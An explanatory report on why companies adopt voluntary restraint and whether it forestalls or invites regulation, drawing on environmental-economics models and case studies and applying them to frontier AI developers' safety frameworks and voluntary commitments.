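# Self-governance by companies and its effect on regulation and lobbying

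## What self-governance, regulation and lobbying mean here

Corporate self-governance is the practice of accepting restraints or oversight that no law requires. American film studios run a ratings system that keeps minors out of some films. JUUL, which makes nicotine vaping devices, limited shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours more than the rules required. Such steps can cost money, so economists and political scientists have long asked why firms take them. One possible reason is political. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, reads JUUL's move as an attempt to prevent stricter rules, such as a ban on all flavoured products. AI companies began to publish safety rules for themselves in 2023, which has raised the same suspicion, but also the hope that voluntary rules will become law.

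A self-governance mechanism can be a safety framework, a code of conduct, an audit or an oversight board. When several firms join the same one, it is a voluntary programme, whoever runs it. "Voluntary" means that the state does not require firms to join. *Green Clubs*, a review of environmental programmes (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), still counts a programme as voluntary when customers or campaigners push firms into it. Regulation is a binding rule from a public authority. Firms forestall regulation when they prevent, delay or weaken it through voluntary restraint. Much of the academic literature calls this "preemption", a term that is ambiguous in the United States, where it also means that a federal law overrides state laws.

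Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their main self-governance mechanism is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if its models reach set thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these documents as if-then commitments. For example, a company may commit to certain safeguards if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Twenty companies had promised one at or after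 a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

These documents are no longer purely voluntary. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" in February 2026, but California law already required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) handles the overlap with two documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go further. Strictly speaking, a frontier developer's self-governance in late 2026 is only what it does beyond the legal minimum.

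### Who sets the standard, who checks it and what follows a breach

*Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, divides environmental programmes into three types: unilateral commitments by polluters, agreements that industry negotiates with government, and public schemes that firms may join. "Unilateral" covers both a promise by one company and a code for a whole industry. The two are better separated, because a single company may want an advantage over its competitors and an industry association usually does not. Potoski and Prakash add programmes run by non-governmental organisations.

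| Who sets the standard | AI example | Non-AI example | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | JUUL's limit on flavoured products | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Bad publicity; the company can also rewrite the promise |
| An industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Responsible Care (chemicals) | Members; in Canada, a committee that includes community representatives | Pressure from peers and damage to reputation |
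| A government, with firms' consent | 2023 White House commitments | EMAS, the European Union's environmental audit scheme | White House: nobody. EMAS: reviewers | White House: no penalty. EMAS: no certification |
| An independent organisation | METR's 2026 risk assessment | ISO 14001 (environmental management) | The organisation itself or outside auditors | Critical findings in public, or no certificate |

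The White House commitments are the clearest case of a standard set up without any way to monitor compliance. Sixteen companies signed between July 2023 and July 2024, stating that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge, using evidence from their own publications. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Secrecy may explain some of that gap, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, but without monitoring, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding details or neglecting security.

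Potoski and Prakash name three ways to hold members to their commitments: outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. Most AI arrangements rely on what Haufler, in *A Public Role for the Private Sector*, calls "soft enforcement", meaning reputation and public pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally. It also describes self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism behind those commitments, which is now too strong because some outside checks exist. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, and the company must brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with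 a say over its board. But these checks are recent and partial. Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

The complaint that companies can revise their policies unilaterally is valid. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. By comparison, a change to an ISO standard such as ISO 14001 needs the approval of two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members. Frequent revision may be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but a legislator who decides to wait because a good voluntary rule exists is relying on a rule that the company can change within weeks.

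Writers differ on how much outside checking "self-regulation" can include. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the word only for AI companies that govern themselves without independent certification, and excludes consortia with accredited laboratories or auditors. ISO 14001 would not qualify under that definition. The environmental researchers use the word more broadly, which is more helpful for comparing industries because it leaves open whether outside checks change the political effect.

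### Three questions with different answers

Whether self-governance is good or bad for regulation depends on the question. One question is whether voluntary restraint changes the odds that a law passes and the law's stringency, meaning how much it requires of firms beyond what they would otherwise do. Another is whether an existing law works better when firms have their own codes and audits. A third is whether self-governing firms support or oppose a proposed law.

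In the United States in the early 2000s, voluntary emissions cuts could make a climate law less likely even while a company that had made such cuts argued for one. The aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from a 1990 benchmark, and an executive spoke enthusiastically of the firm's decision to testify for mandatory climate legislation. At the same time, Lyon (2003) writes in the magazine *Regulation*, the Bush administration was pressing industries for voluntary commitments that would reduce the political demand for mandatory action. Potoski and Prakash address a separate question, whether voluntary programmes help existing laws work. They cite evidence that facilities with ISO 14001 certification complied better with existing environmental rules in the United States and Mexico.

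Voluntary action can discourage legislation or encourage it, even within one industry. Chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Lyon lists preventing government intervention among the program's main goals. DuPont, a chemical company, volunteered in 1988 to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. At the time, an international treaty required only a 50% cut. By June 1990 governments had tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, and DuPont gained the most because it was the leader in substitutes.

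### Why a simple correlation misleads

Firms respond to regulatory threat, meaning how likely they think a costly rule is. According to Lyon, industry self-regulation tends to emerge "in the shadow of a strong regulatory threat", so it is concentrated in industries where laws were likely anyway. This makes its effect hard to measure by comparing how often industries with and without self-regulation later got laws.

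An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort the count. Suppose 50 industries face an angry legislature and each has a 60% chance of a new law if it does nothing, while another 50 each have a 10% chance. Only the threatened industries adopt codes, which halve their chance of a law. On average, 15 of the industries with codes then get a law, compared with 5 of those without. Self-governance appears to triple the risk of a law, even though it halved the risk for the industries that adopted it.

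The error can run the other way for government-sponsored programmes. Lyon argues that in the United States these tend to appear when political resistance has made anything stronger impossible. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it by June under heavy opposition, and later that year proposed a climate plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes. A researcher who only counted programmes and laws would find voluntary programmes where laws had failed and might blame the programmes, although resistance to the tax explains both. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who started the programme, and pooling all kinds of programme does not cancel it out.

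People can make the same mistake about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". If the deadlines prompted the updates, the updates are not evidence that voluntary action led to the law.

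Selection is a separate problem, because firms that join a programme differ from firms that stay out. In the environmental studies, those that join tend to be larger and to sell to the final consumer, and credible programmes attract many firms that were already doing more than the law required. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have improved their conduct, but it is at least as plausible that large, closely watched companies both join forums and publish more about safety. The study cannot separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include reports to help clarify what companies did differently because they signed.

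Randomised experiments deal with both problems because the researcher randomly assigns what each participant reads. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran them on voters, activists and government officials. Participants gave their view of a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then read about a voluntary effort by companies and gave their view again. The descriptions varied in breadth (half the industry joined, or all of it) and depth (packaging with 30% recycled content, or 70%). A difference between groups must come from the description, because neither regulatory threat nor the character of the firms varies with it. However, the experiments measure opinion just after people read a short text, and lobbyists, party leaders and the passage of time can all affect whether that opinion leads to a statute.

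Comparisons over time use firms' real conduct. A researcher follows firms that joined a programme and firms that did not, and checks whether the gap between them changed after the first group joined. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but it fails if something else affected only one group at the same time. A related approach analyses the decision to join along with the outcome, as Potoski and Prakash (2005) did for ISO 14001 and compliance with the law. These methods are hard to apply to AI because all the frontier companies have signed the Seoul commitments, according to Anterola and colleagues, which leaves no other frontier developer to compare them with.

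The remaining method is case tracing, which means reconstructing who did what, when and for what stated reasons. It can show that a legislator copied a clause from a company's policy, or that a promise came too late to have influenced a vote. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. DuPont's pledge came before the tighter treaty, and Lyon reports that it was widely credited with motivating the change. But strong new evidence of damage to the ozone layer also came before the treaty, and might have been enough by itself. A single case also cannot show how often a pattern occurs. Most of what anyone can say about AI legislation still rests on case tracing.

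### Supporting a law and spending money on one

A company can favour regulation in at least three ways. It can say that its industry needs rules, which is easy and doesn't commit it to any specific provisions. It can back a particular bill by testifying or writing to legislators, which is more informative because a bill has definite provisions and opponents. Or it can spend money on lobbyists or elections. These often conflict. A firm may call for regulation every year but oppose every bill, or endorse a bill after its lobbyists have removed the section on penalties. Alcoa's position was specific. It had already made large emission reductions, and it wanted any law that handed out emission permits to give credit for past reductions.

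Spending is the easiest of these to count but the hardest to interpret. Companies that lobby the US Congress file quarterly reports listing their total spending and the issues and bills involved, but not which side they took. The total may also combine spending on a safety bill with spending on taxes, government contracts and trade. An industry's combined spending is even harder to interpret, because its members may be lobbying against each other. Lyon recalls that eastern producers of high-sulphur coal once joined environmentalists to win a rule requiring scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on all new coal-fired power units. The rule applied even to units burning cleaner western coal, which lost its cost advantage.

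A company's position on a rule is even harder to infer from its election spending, because the candidates and campaign groups it funds also hold views on many other issues. Finding out which outcome a company lobbied for requires reading its letters on specific bills, its testimony and the amendments it requested, then checking whether the groups it funds worked for the same result.

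## Why voluntary restraint might prevent a law or bring one on

To get a law passed, people have to learn about a problem, agree on what they want and press legislators who are busy with other things. If companies fix part of the problem themselves, people have less to gain from a campaign and may not bother, so voluntary restraint might prevent a law. It might also bring one on, because legislators often don't know how much a rule would cost, and when a company already meets a strict standard, they can see that at least one company can afford it.

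Economists have modeled both arguments. The models are not evidence of how often voluntary restraint prevents a law or brings one on, but they make the assumptions behind each argument explicit. One assumption behind the argument that restraint prevents laws fits AI companies badly.

### How restraint can stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents the standard model of forestalling, which has three stages. First, the firms in a polluting industry choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. Next, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. Entering has a fixed cost, because people must learn how the pollution affects them, find out which policies would help and agree on a strategy. If they enter, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the size of the cut the law requires depends on how much each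 side spends. Finally, the firms compete in the market, and their production costs rise with the total cut, both voluntary and required.

When firms cut pollution voluntarily, citizens gain less from further cuts, so they spend less on lobbying for a law. For example, someone who lives beside a river that is already half clean benefits less from the next tonne of waste removed. Firms have already made their cheapest cuts, so they lobby harder against a law that would require more expensive ones. Maxwell and colleagues say that restraint makes citizens "soft" and firms "tough". Both changes reduce the additional cuts that the law requires. But under the paper's main assumptions, this reduction is smaller than the voluntary cut, so total pollution still ends up lower than it would have been without the voluntary cut.

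Firms would rather avoid a political fight over a law, and they often can by restraining themselves voluntarily, because citizens have to pay for a campaign to get a law but get voluntary restraint for free. A voluntary cut can therefore be smaller than the one a law would require and still leave citizens just as well off.

Suppose a law is worth 10 to citizens, a campaign costs them 6, and campaigns always succeed. Citizens gain 4 by campaigning. If firms voluntarily do something worth 4 to citizens, citizens have no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid a law worth 10. If a campaign costs only 1, citizens gain 9 from it, so firms have to offer 9 to prevent it. If a campaign costs 12, citizens would lose 2 by campaigning, so the firms don't need to offer anything.

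In this simple version, firms still benefit from forestalling a law when a campaign costs citizens 1, since giving up 9 is better than giving up 10. Forestalling fails in the full model because citizens keep whatever firms have already done and can campaign for more. Suppose each unit of voluntary restraint reduces what a later law would add by three-quarters of a unit. If firms have already given 8, a campaign brings the total to 12 instead of 10. A larger offer therefore raises the total citizens can win by campaigning, so firms must offer more than the simple version implies. If each unit costs firms as much as it is worth to citizens, and fighting a campaign costs firms 1, a law costs them 11 when they have done nothing beforehand.

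| Cost of a campaign | Restraint needed, simple version | Restraint needed if citizens keep earlier gains | Firms that can agree on a joint plan | Ten firms that each decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | Fight the law | Fight the law |
| 3 | 7 | 9.3 | Forestall | Fight the law |
| 6 | 4 | 5.3 | Forestall | Forestall |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing | Do nothing |

When a campaign costs 1, firms would have to give 12 to avoid a law that costs them 11, so they do better to give nothing and fight. With these numbers, firms that act together can forestall a law when a campaign costs between about 1.8 and 10.

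Free-riding narrows that range. Suppose a campaign costs 3 and ten equal firms must each give 0.93. All ten would be better off than under a law, which would cost each firm 1.1. But if one firm gives nothing while the other nine pay their share, the campaign that follows adds only 3.7 in total, because the nine have already done so much. The defector's share of that, plus its lobbying costs, is 0.47, so each firm prefers to leave restraint to the others and the plan fails. When a campaign costs 6, each firm's share is 0.53 and a defector would pay 0.74, so all ten have a reason to stay in. Without a joint plan, forestalling works only when a campaign costs between about 5.1 and 10.

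Maxwell and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether having many firms stops an industry from forestalling a law, because the number of firms also affects how strict the law would be, and so how much restraint is needed to avoid it. They cite Seema Arora and Timothy Cason's study of a voluntary programme, which found more participation in industries not dominated by a few firms. The small number of frontier AI developers makes a joint plan easier, but they may still not restrain themselves enough to prevent a law.

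The example ignores the fact that real campaigns often fail. A campaign that might fail is worth less to citizens, so firms can prevent it with less restraint. Citizens may also misjudge what firms have done. If they believe a safety policy is worth 4 when it is worth 1, firms can forestall the law with a quarter of the restraint otherwise needed. The example has a single campaign cost, but in the full model part of that cost is lobbying money, which depends on how hard the other side fights. If lobbying is expensive enough, firms can forestall a law even when getting organised costs citizens nothing. Both the example and the model assume that legislators respond to pressure and have no views of their own, and that all firms are identical, so none can gain from a law that hurts its competitors.

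### Promises that firms can withdraw

Maxwell and colleagues also assume that firms cannot undo their restraint. Their examples include cleaner machinery built into a factory and a legal agreement that lets an environmental group decide how a company logs a forest. They say in a note that voluntary cuts would have no strategic effect without this assumption.

In the worked example, firms promise restraint worth 4, citizens call off their campaign, and the firms then drop the promise. Citizens are left with nothing and must start again. If they expect this, they will ignore the promise and campaign at once. The promise can hold only if firms expect that breaking it would revive the campaign.

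This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, because companies can rewrite their frontier safety frameworks whenever they like, except where a law now limits them. A framework is more like a promise than an investment in new machinery. Some of the work behind it is harder to undo, such as a security system the company has already paid for, but a commitment to pause development costs the company nothing until it applies.

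Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, worked out when a firm would keep a promise that no court can enforce. A regulator and a polluter agree on a level of pollution cuts. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator asks the legislature for a law, and the polluter can lobby to weaken it. Punishment comes late, so its weight depends on how much the polluter cares about the future. The polluter complies only if

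C(B) ≤ δ × [C(L) + x(L)]

where C(B) is the cost of keeping the agreement, C(L) is the cost of obeying the law, x(L) is what the polluter would spend on lobbying, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a cost in the next period matters today. In the example above, keeping the promise costs 4 and the law costs 11 including lobbying. A firm with a δ of 0.9 keeps its word, because 9.9 is more than 4. A firm with a δ of 0.3 compares 4 with 3.3 and breaks the promise. It may still sign, because signing delays the law.

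Glachant's formula assumes that the regulator can still get a law later, which may not be true. Public anger after a disaster lowers the cost of a campaign for a law, but that anger fades. If firms make a promise when a campaign costs 6, and two years later it costs 12, they can safely drop the promise. A promise that costs little to make and takes a year to test is most useful to a firm in this situation.

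Whether such an agreement is better for society than a law also depends on how easily lobbyists can influence the legislature. If they have a lot of influence, the law would be weak, which makes an agreement look better by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking it. Glachant's 2004 draft concluded that agreements beat legislation either when lobbying has little effect and the polluter cares a lot about the future, or when lobbying has a strong effect and the polluter cares little. The published version, *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007), instead requires that lobbying be very effective and that neither the polluter nor the regulator discount the future heavily. The answer evidently depends on details of the model, so neither version is a safe guide to a particular industry. The link between punishment and compliance is more robust. It fits the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment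 Report* (2007), which reported from other reviews of climate agreements that many would work better if governments had a real threat ready in case firms missed their targets.

### Who gains when no law passes

Maxwell and colleagues find that when firms forestall a law by restraining themselves, under certain conditions both the firms and citizens are better off than if the firms had done nothing and citizens had won a law.

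Restraint leaves firms better off, since they would not otherwise have chosen it. Citizens benefit too. If they campaign after restraint, they get a larger total cut and spend less on lobbying than if firms had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign after restraint, that must be at least as good for them as campaigning at that point, and so better than campaigning against unrestrained firms. In the example where a campaign costs 6, citizens get 5.3 from restraint, while a campaign against unrestrained firms would have left them with 10 minus 6, or 4. The firms pay 5.3 instead of 11.

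One condition is that lobbying by one side must not greatly change how effective an extra dollar is for the other side. If it does, restraint might weaken citizens so much that they would end up with less from a lobbying fight. Maxwell and colleagues say theory gives no reason to expect this effect to go in either direction, so they assume it is small. The restraint must also be binding, and citizens must understand what they are getting.

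Even when voluntary restraint leaves citizens better off than an expensive campaign would, pollution control may still fall short of what is best for society. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces too little of it, because free-riding is a bigger problem for a large public than for a small group of firms, and voluntary restraint may produce even less. In the example, pollution falls by about half as much as it would under a law, and citizens accept this only because they avoid the cost of campaigning. The calculation also leaves out people who are harmed but take no part in the politics. For AI that could be a large group, because an accident or an attack could hurt people in countries with no say over the company's rules.

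Their result implies, oddly, that a government can leave citizens worse off by helping them organise. Suppose a subsidy reduces the cost of a campaign from 3 to 1. In the table, firms that can act together now stop restraining themselves and fight. Citizens win their law but end up with 9, down from the 9.3 they had before the subsidy without campaigning. A difference of 0.3 in a toy example deserves little weight, but its direction matches their result. Because of that result, Maxwell and colleagues suggest that governments should be careful about funding consumer advocates, and that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution cuts.

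Hansen is more pessimistic. In *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (1997), Hansen modelled how governments make and carry out such agreements and could not rule out that some would raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. In a later model by Hansen, as Glachant describes it, a politically biased regulator negotiates with the polluter, although the legislature would have passed a better law. If the regulator and the polluter have similar interests, they can strike a deal that suits them both and bypasses the legislature. Maxwell and colleagues' model has no such regulator.

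### Toxic chemicals in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested one claim from their theory, that firms restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. They studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. No rule limited these releases at the time, but a 1986 federal law made companies report them, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Total releases fell by 40% over the period.

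For each state and year, Maxwell and colleagues divided releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. They measured regulatory threat by the number of residents per thousand who belonged to either of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and are already organised, so they should find it easier to campaign. Clean states might also attract environmentalists, so low pollution could be causing high membership. To reduce this problem, the researchers first predicted membership from other variables, including education and voting, and then used the predicted figure to explain releases.

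States with more predicted members had lower releases. The typical state had 2.2 members per thousand residents, and one more member per thousand was associated with a release rate about 5% below the average. This estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. In a separate comparison, states that started out dirtier cut their releases more, as did states with more members.

Release rates also converged across all states except Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that disclosure had made it easy enough for citizens to organise that firms in other states worried, while organising in Montana was still too hard for citizens to pose a threat. They note that the Anaconda Copper company dominated the state's politics for decades. One state with unusual industries is thin evidence for this guess, and they say they cannot test it properly without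 data from before 1987.

The study's main limitation is that it measures whether threats lead to restraint, but not whether restraint leads to fewer or weaker laws, which the forestalling theory also requires. The data don't show whether states with larger cuts passed fewer laws on toxic chemicals. The results are consistent with forestalling, but firms could have made cuts in response to the threat and got the laws anyway.

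The threat may not have been regulatory either. Environmental groups can also embarrass companies, organise their customers and talk to their investors. According to earlier research that Maxwell and colleagues cite, the stock market value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day of the first disclosure, and the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. Investors may have feared new laws, lawsuits or lost sales. Education and voting could also affect pollution by routes other than environmental groups, for example if states with more graduates have newer factories. If so, the two-step method would not remove the bias.

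Two of the three researchers later found reasons to doubt that the threat of regulation explained the cuts. The 1998 version of the study suggested that the federal 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals, may have signalled a threat of federal rules. But none of the current and former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials Lyon and Maxwell spoke to for *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) named such threats as an important reason for the agency's voluntary programmes. By most accounts, 33/50 began when large polluters, embarrassed by the disclosures, asked the agency for public recognition of their cuts. Other programmes attracted firms with practical help. Johnson & Johnson joined several energy programmes mainly for benefits such as free software, technical advice and case studies of what other companies had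 saved. Some voluntary restraint therefore has little to do with stopping a law, even if it later has that effect.

### Later laws and weaker laws

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms have one chance to restrain themselves and citizens have one chance to respond, but in real politics both can wait. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled a firm, a regulator and an activist group that can organise a boycott, all acting over time. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves the cost of administering public rules but also leads to delay.

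A regulator who thinks a firm may soon fix a problem has a reason to hold off. Suppose a rule would cost a government 3 to write and enforce, the harm amounts to 1 a year, and each year there is a 50% chance that the firm will restrain itself. Waiting a year allows 1 in harm but has a 50% chance of saving the 3, an average saving of 1.5, so the regulator waits. If the firm does nothing, the same calculation applies a year later and the regulator waits again. On average the harm continues for two years, whereas the regulator would act immediately if the firm could not regulate itself. The firm's choice also depends on how likely the regulator is to step in, so each side can end up waiting for the other.

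Whether activists gain from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. With no active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and costs firms money. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid public rules, and Egorov and Harstad find that this "private politics" then benefits firms and harms activists. They say their model fits the pattern of more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, but this comparison is very broad, since the two differ in many other ways.

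They add in a 2018 article for the LSE USAPP blog that boycotts should be more common and successful in highly competitive industries, where customers can easily switch and firms have thin margins. The boycott part of the model therefore applies only partly to frontier AI. An individual can switch chatbots in a minute, but a business that has built its products on one developer's AI model may find it harder. The argument about waiting applies more easily because it does not depend on boycotts. A legislator who expects companies to publish better frameworks next year has a reason to leave a bill until then.

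Early restraint may also affect how strict an eventual law is. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with two firms, one with a better product, and a government that plans to set a minimum quality standard. If the better firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets the standard, the government chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a minimum standard normally makes both firms improve their products and lower their prices.

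In models of this kind, firms earn more when their products differ, because similar products compete on price. The better firm therefore has a reason to keep the minimum standard low, even though it could easily meet a higher one. Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays after a legislature orders a standard, because they give the leading firm time to commit before the standard is set. The same could happen with AI if a law required safety frameworks but left an agency or a standards body to fill in the details later. Companies would have time to settle on a practice, and a regulator might hesitate to set a standard that made it obsolete. But the model assumes that customers pay for quality, and they pay for AI safety only in part.

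### Restraint as evidence that a rule is affordable

The idea that companies restrain themselves to forestall a law doesn't easily explain why some then ask for one. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) offers an explanation. In the model, a government wants to require a cleaner technology only if it is cheap, but only the firms know the cost. One firm can use the technology more cheaply than its competitor. If that firm adopts it early, the government may conclude that the cost is low and require it for everyone. The early adopter then gains because the rule costs its competitor more.

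A firm could tell the government that the technology is cheap, but the government would have no reason to believe it, since the firm benefits from the rule whether or not that is true. Adopting the technology early is more convincing because it costs the firm money, and it costs more when the technology is expensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that compliance is cheap. A rule would bring a net benefit of 10 if compliance is cheap and a net loss of 10 if it is expensive. On average the rule would lose 4, so the government does nothing. A firm would gain 5 from the rule in either case. Adopting the technology early would cost the firm 2 if compliance is cheap and 6 if it is expensive, so it adopts early only if compliance is cheap. When the government sees the firm adopt, it can be sure that compliance is cheap, and it passes the rule.

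Early adoption is a less reliable signal when the firm has more to gain from the rule. If the firm would gain 8, adopting early could be profitable even when compliance is expensive, so the government can't treat adoption as proof that compliance is cheap. In the equilibrium that Denicolò considers more reasonable, the firm in this example always adopts early when compliance is cheap and does so 43% of the time when it is expensive. The government responds to early adoption with a rule 75% of the time, which leaves a 22.5% chance overall that it passes a rule that does more harm than good. Denicolò calls the excess early adoption "over-overcompliance".

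Signalling works only under four conditions. The early adopter must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise. The rule must be worthwhile only if compliance is cheap. The government must be doubtful enough that it would not have imposed the rule anyway. Firms must care enough about profits after the rule takes effect. Denicolò accepts that these conditions are restrictive and presents signalling as an addition to the forestalling theory.

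Denicolò's best example is Arco, an oil company that developed a cleaner petrol called EC-X in the 1980s and asked California's Air Resources Board to base its 1996 performance standards on it. The industry association opposed the new rules, which would make refining much more expensive, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. According to a study by Jennifer Brown that Denicolò cites, the industry became more concentrated after the state tightened the rules, so Arco may have gained at its competitors' expense. DuPont similarly supported limits on CFCs, for which it had patented substitutes.

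Denicolò also notes that firms have often gone beyond existing rules shortly before governments tightened them. Firms did so before the American energy standards for appliances in 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. This is weak evidence for signalling, because a firm that expects a rule next year may simply buy the equipment early. Lutz and colleagues, who described both cases, said it was hard to tell whether firms wanted to influence the standards or were only preparing for them.

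With AI, the government may be unsure whether the dangers are real as well as how much a rule would cost companies. A published framework can show that a company is able to test its models for dangerous capabilities and still release them on time. This should reassure a legislator who worries that a testing requirement would stop development, but it is less likely to persuade one who doubts that the dangers are real. Because a framework takes little effort to write, it is weak evidence that a rule is affordable. Actual test results or expensive security measures would be better evidence, at least for companies of the same size.

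### Fewer opponents and higher expectations

Restraint can also make a law easier to pass by reducing the number of firms with a reason to oppose it. In the model Lyon and Maxwell published in 2000, Congress is less likely to pass a pollution tax when industry would lose more from it. Firms that have already adopted a cleaner technology don't pay the tax, so each early adopter reduces the industry's losses and its opposition, although the government also has less pollution left to tax.

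This is consistent with the claim that restraint makes firms "tough", because the two effects apply to different laws. A company that has already made cheap cuts will fight a law that demands further, expensive ones. A law that requires only what the company already does costs it little and puts the same burden on competitors. A bill modelled on existing company policies should therefore meet less resistance, and change less, than one that goes beyond them.

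Voluntary action may also raise what people expect. Once one company shows that it can meet a standard, its competitors have to explain why they can't, and a practice that looked ambitious may come to look like the minimum. Voluntary action can forestall a law only if people feel that enough has been done. If they compare every firm with the best one, restraint by a single company makes the rest look worse. Firms differ less when nearly all of them join a programme, and in the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, only such broad programmes reduced support for regulation.

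### Why a low-cost firm may hide its costs

A company that reveals low costs may also lead regulators to treat it more strictly. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2014) studies regulators who can decide how strictly to apply a law to each firm. In this setting, self-regulation affects both how likely a law is and what form it takes.

In the revised paper, *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a firm with low costs can do as little as the rest of its industry, or much more. Doing as little reduces the chance of a law only slightly, but the firm can still ask for flexible treatment if one passes. Doing much more reduces the chance further but reveals to the regulator that the firm's costs are low, so the firm becomes a target for strict enforcement if the law passes anyway. The Erb Institute's summary of the research, *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal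 That They Are “Green?”* (2018), calls this a "double-edged sword".

Suppose the chance of a law is 50% if the firm blends in and 30% if it stands out. The law will cost the firm 10 if the regulator treats it like everyone else, but 20 if the regulator knows the firm can do more. Blending in then has an expected cost of 5, while standing out has an expected cost of 6 plus the cost of the restraint itself. The firm is better off blending in, even though standing out would make the law less likely.

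In Denicolò's model, by contrast, the law sets the same rule for all firms, so a firm with low costs wants the government to know about them. When regulators can ask more of one firm than another, a low-cost firm has a reason not to reveal them. An AI law that applies the same published duties to every large developer should therefore discourage voluntary work less than one that lets officials set separate requirements for each company. Under separate requirements, a developer might hold back a new safety test because it expects officials to make the test compulsory for that developer alone.

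### When each effect should win

Under both the forestalling and signalling theories, a firm can restrain itself and a stricter law can follow. Denicolò points out that someone who favours the forestalling theory can always reply that the attempt failed, or that the law would have been even stricter without it. That sequence alone can't settle which theory is right, but other facts about the firms and the law can help.

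| What to check | Restraint should make a law less likely | Restraint should make a law more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every firm | One firm, or a few with lower costs |
| What the law would require | Much more than firms already do | About what the leading firms already do |
| What legislators are unsure about | Whether the problem still needs a law | Whether firms can afford to comply |
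| What the restrained firms want | No law | A law that costs their competitors more |

Voluntary restraint prevents a law only when people care enough to threaten firms with one but find it hard to organise. After a disaster, when a movement already exists and newspapers cover the subject every day, firms would have to give up more than avoiding a law is worth to them. When hardly anyone is paying attention, no law is coming for restraint to prevent. Researchers can measure the threat directly by counting active campaign groups, bills and news stories from before the firms acted, which is better than judging it afterwards by whether a law passed.

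AI companies meet some of the conditions on each side of the table. Most of the leading developers signed the same commitments in Seoul, which makes their restraint more likely to forestall a law, although some, such as China's DeepSeek, did not sign. But legislators can also use the companies' frameworks as a ready-made text, which the largest companies can already follow but smaller developers may find much harder to follow. A bill that turns the frameworks into law should be easier to pass than one that requires licences or limits on training. The theory predicts that voluntary restraint will help the weaker bill and hurt the stronger one, so the number of laws passed could rise while the rules that companies most want to avoid become less likely.

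## Whether voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation

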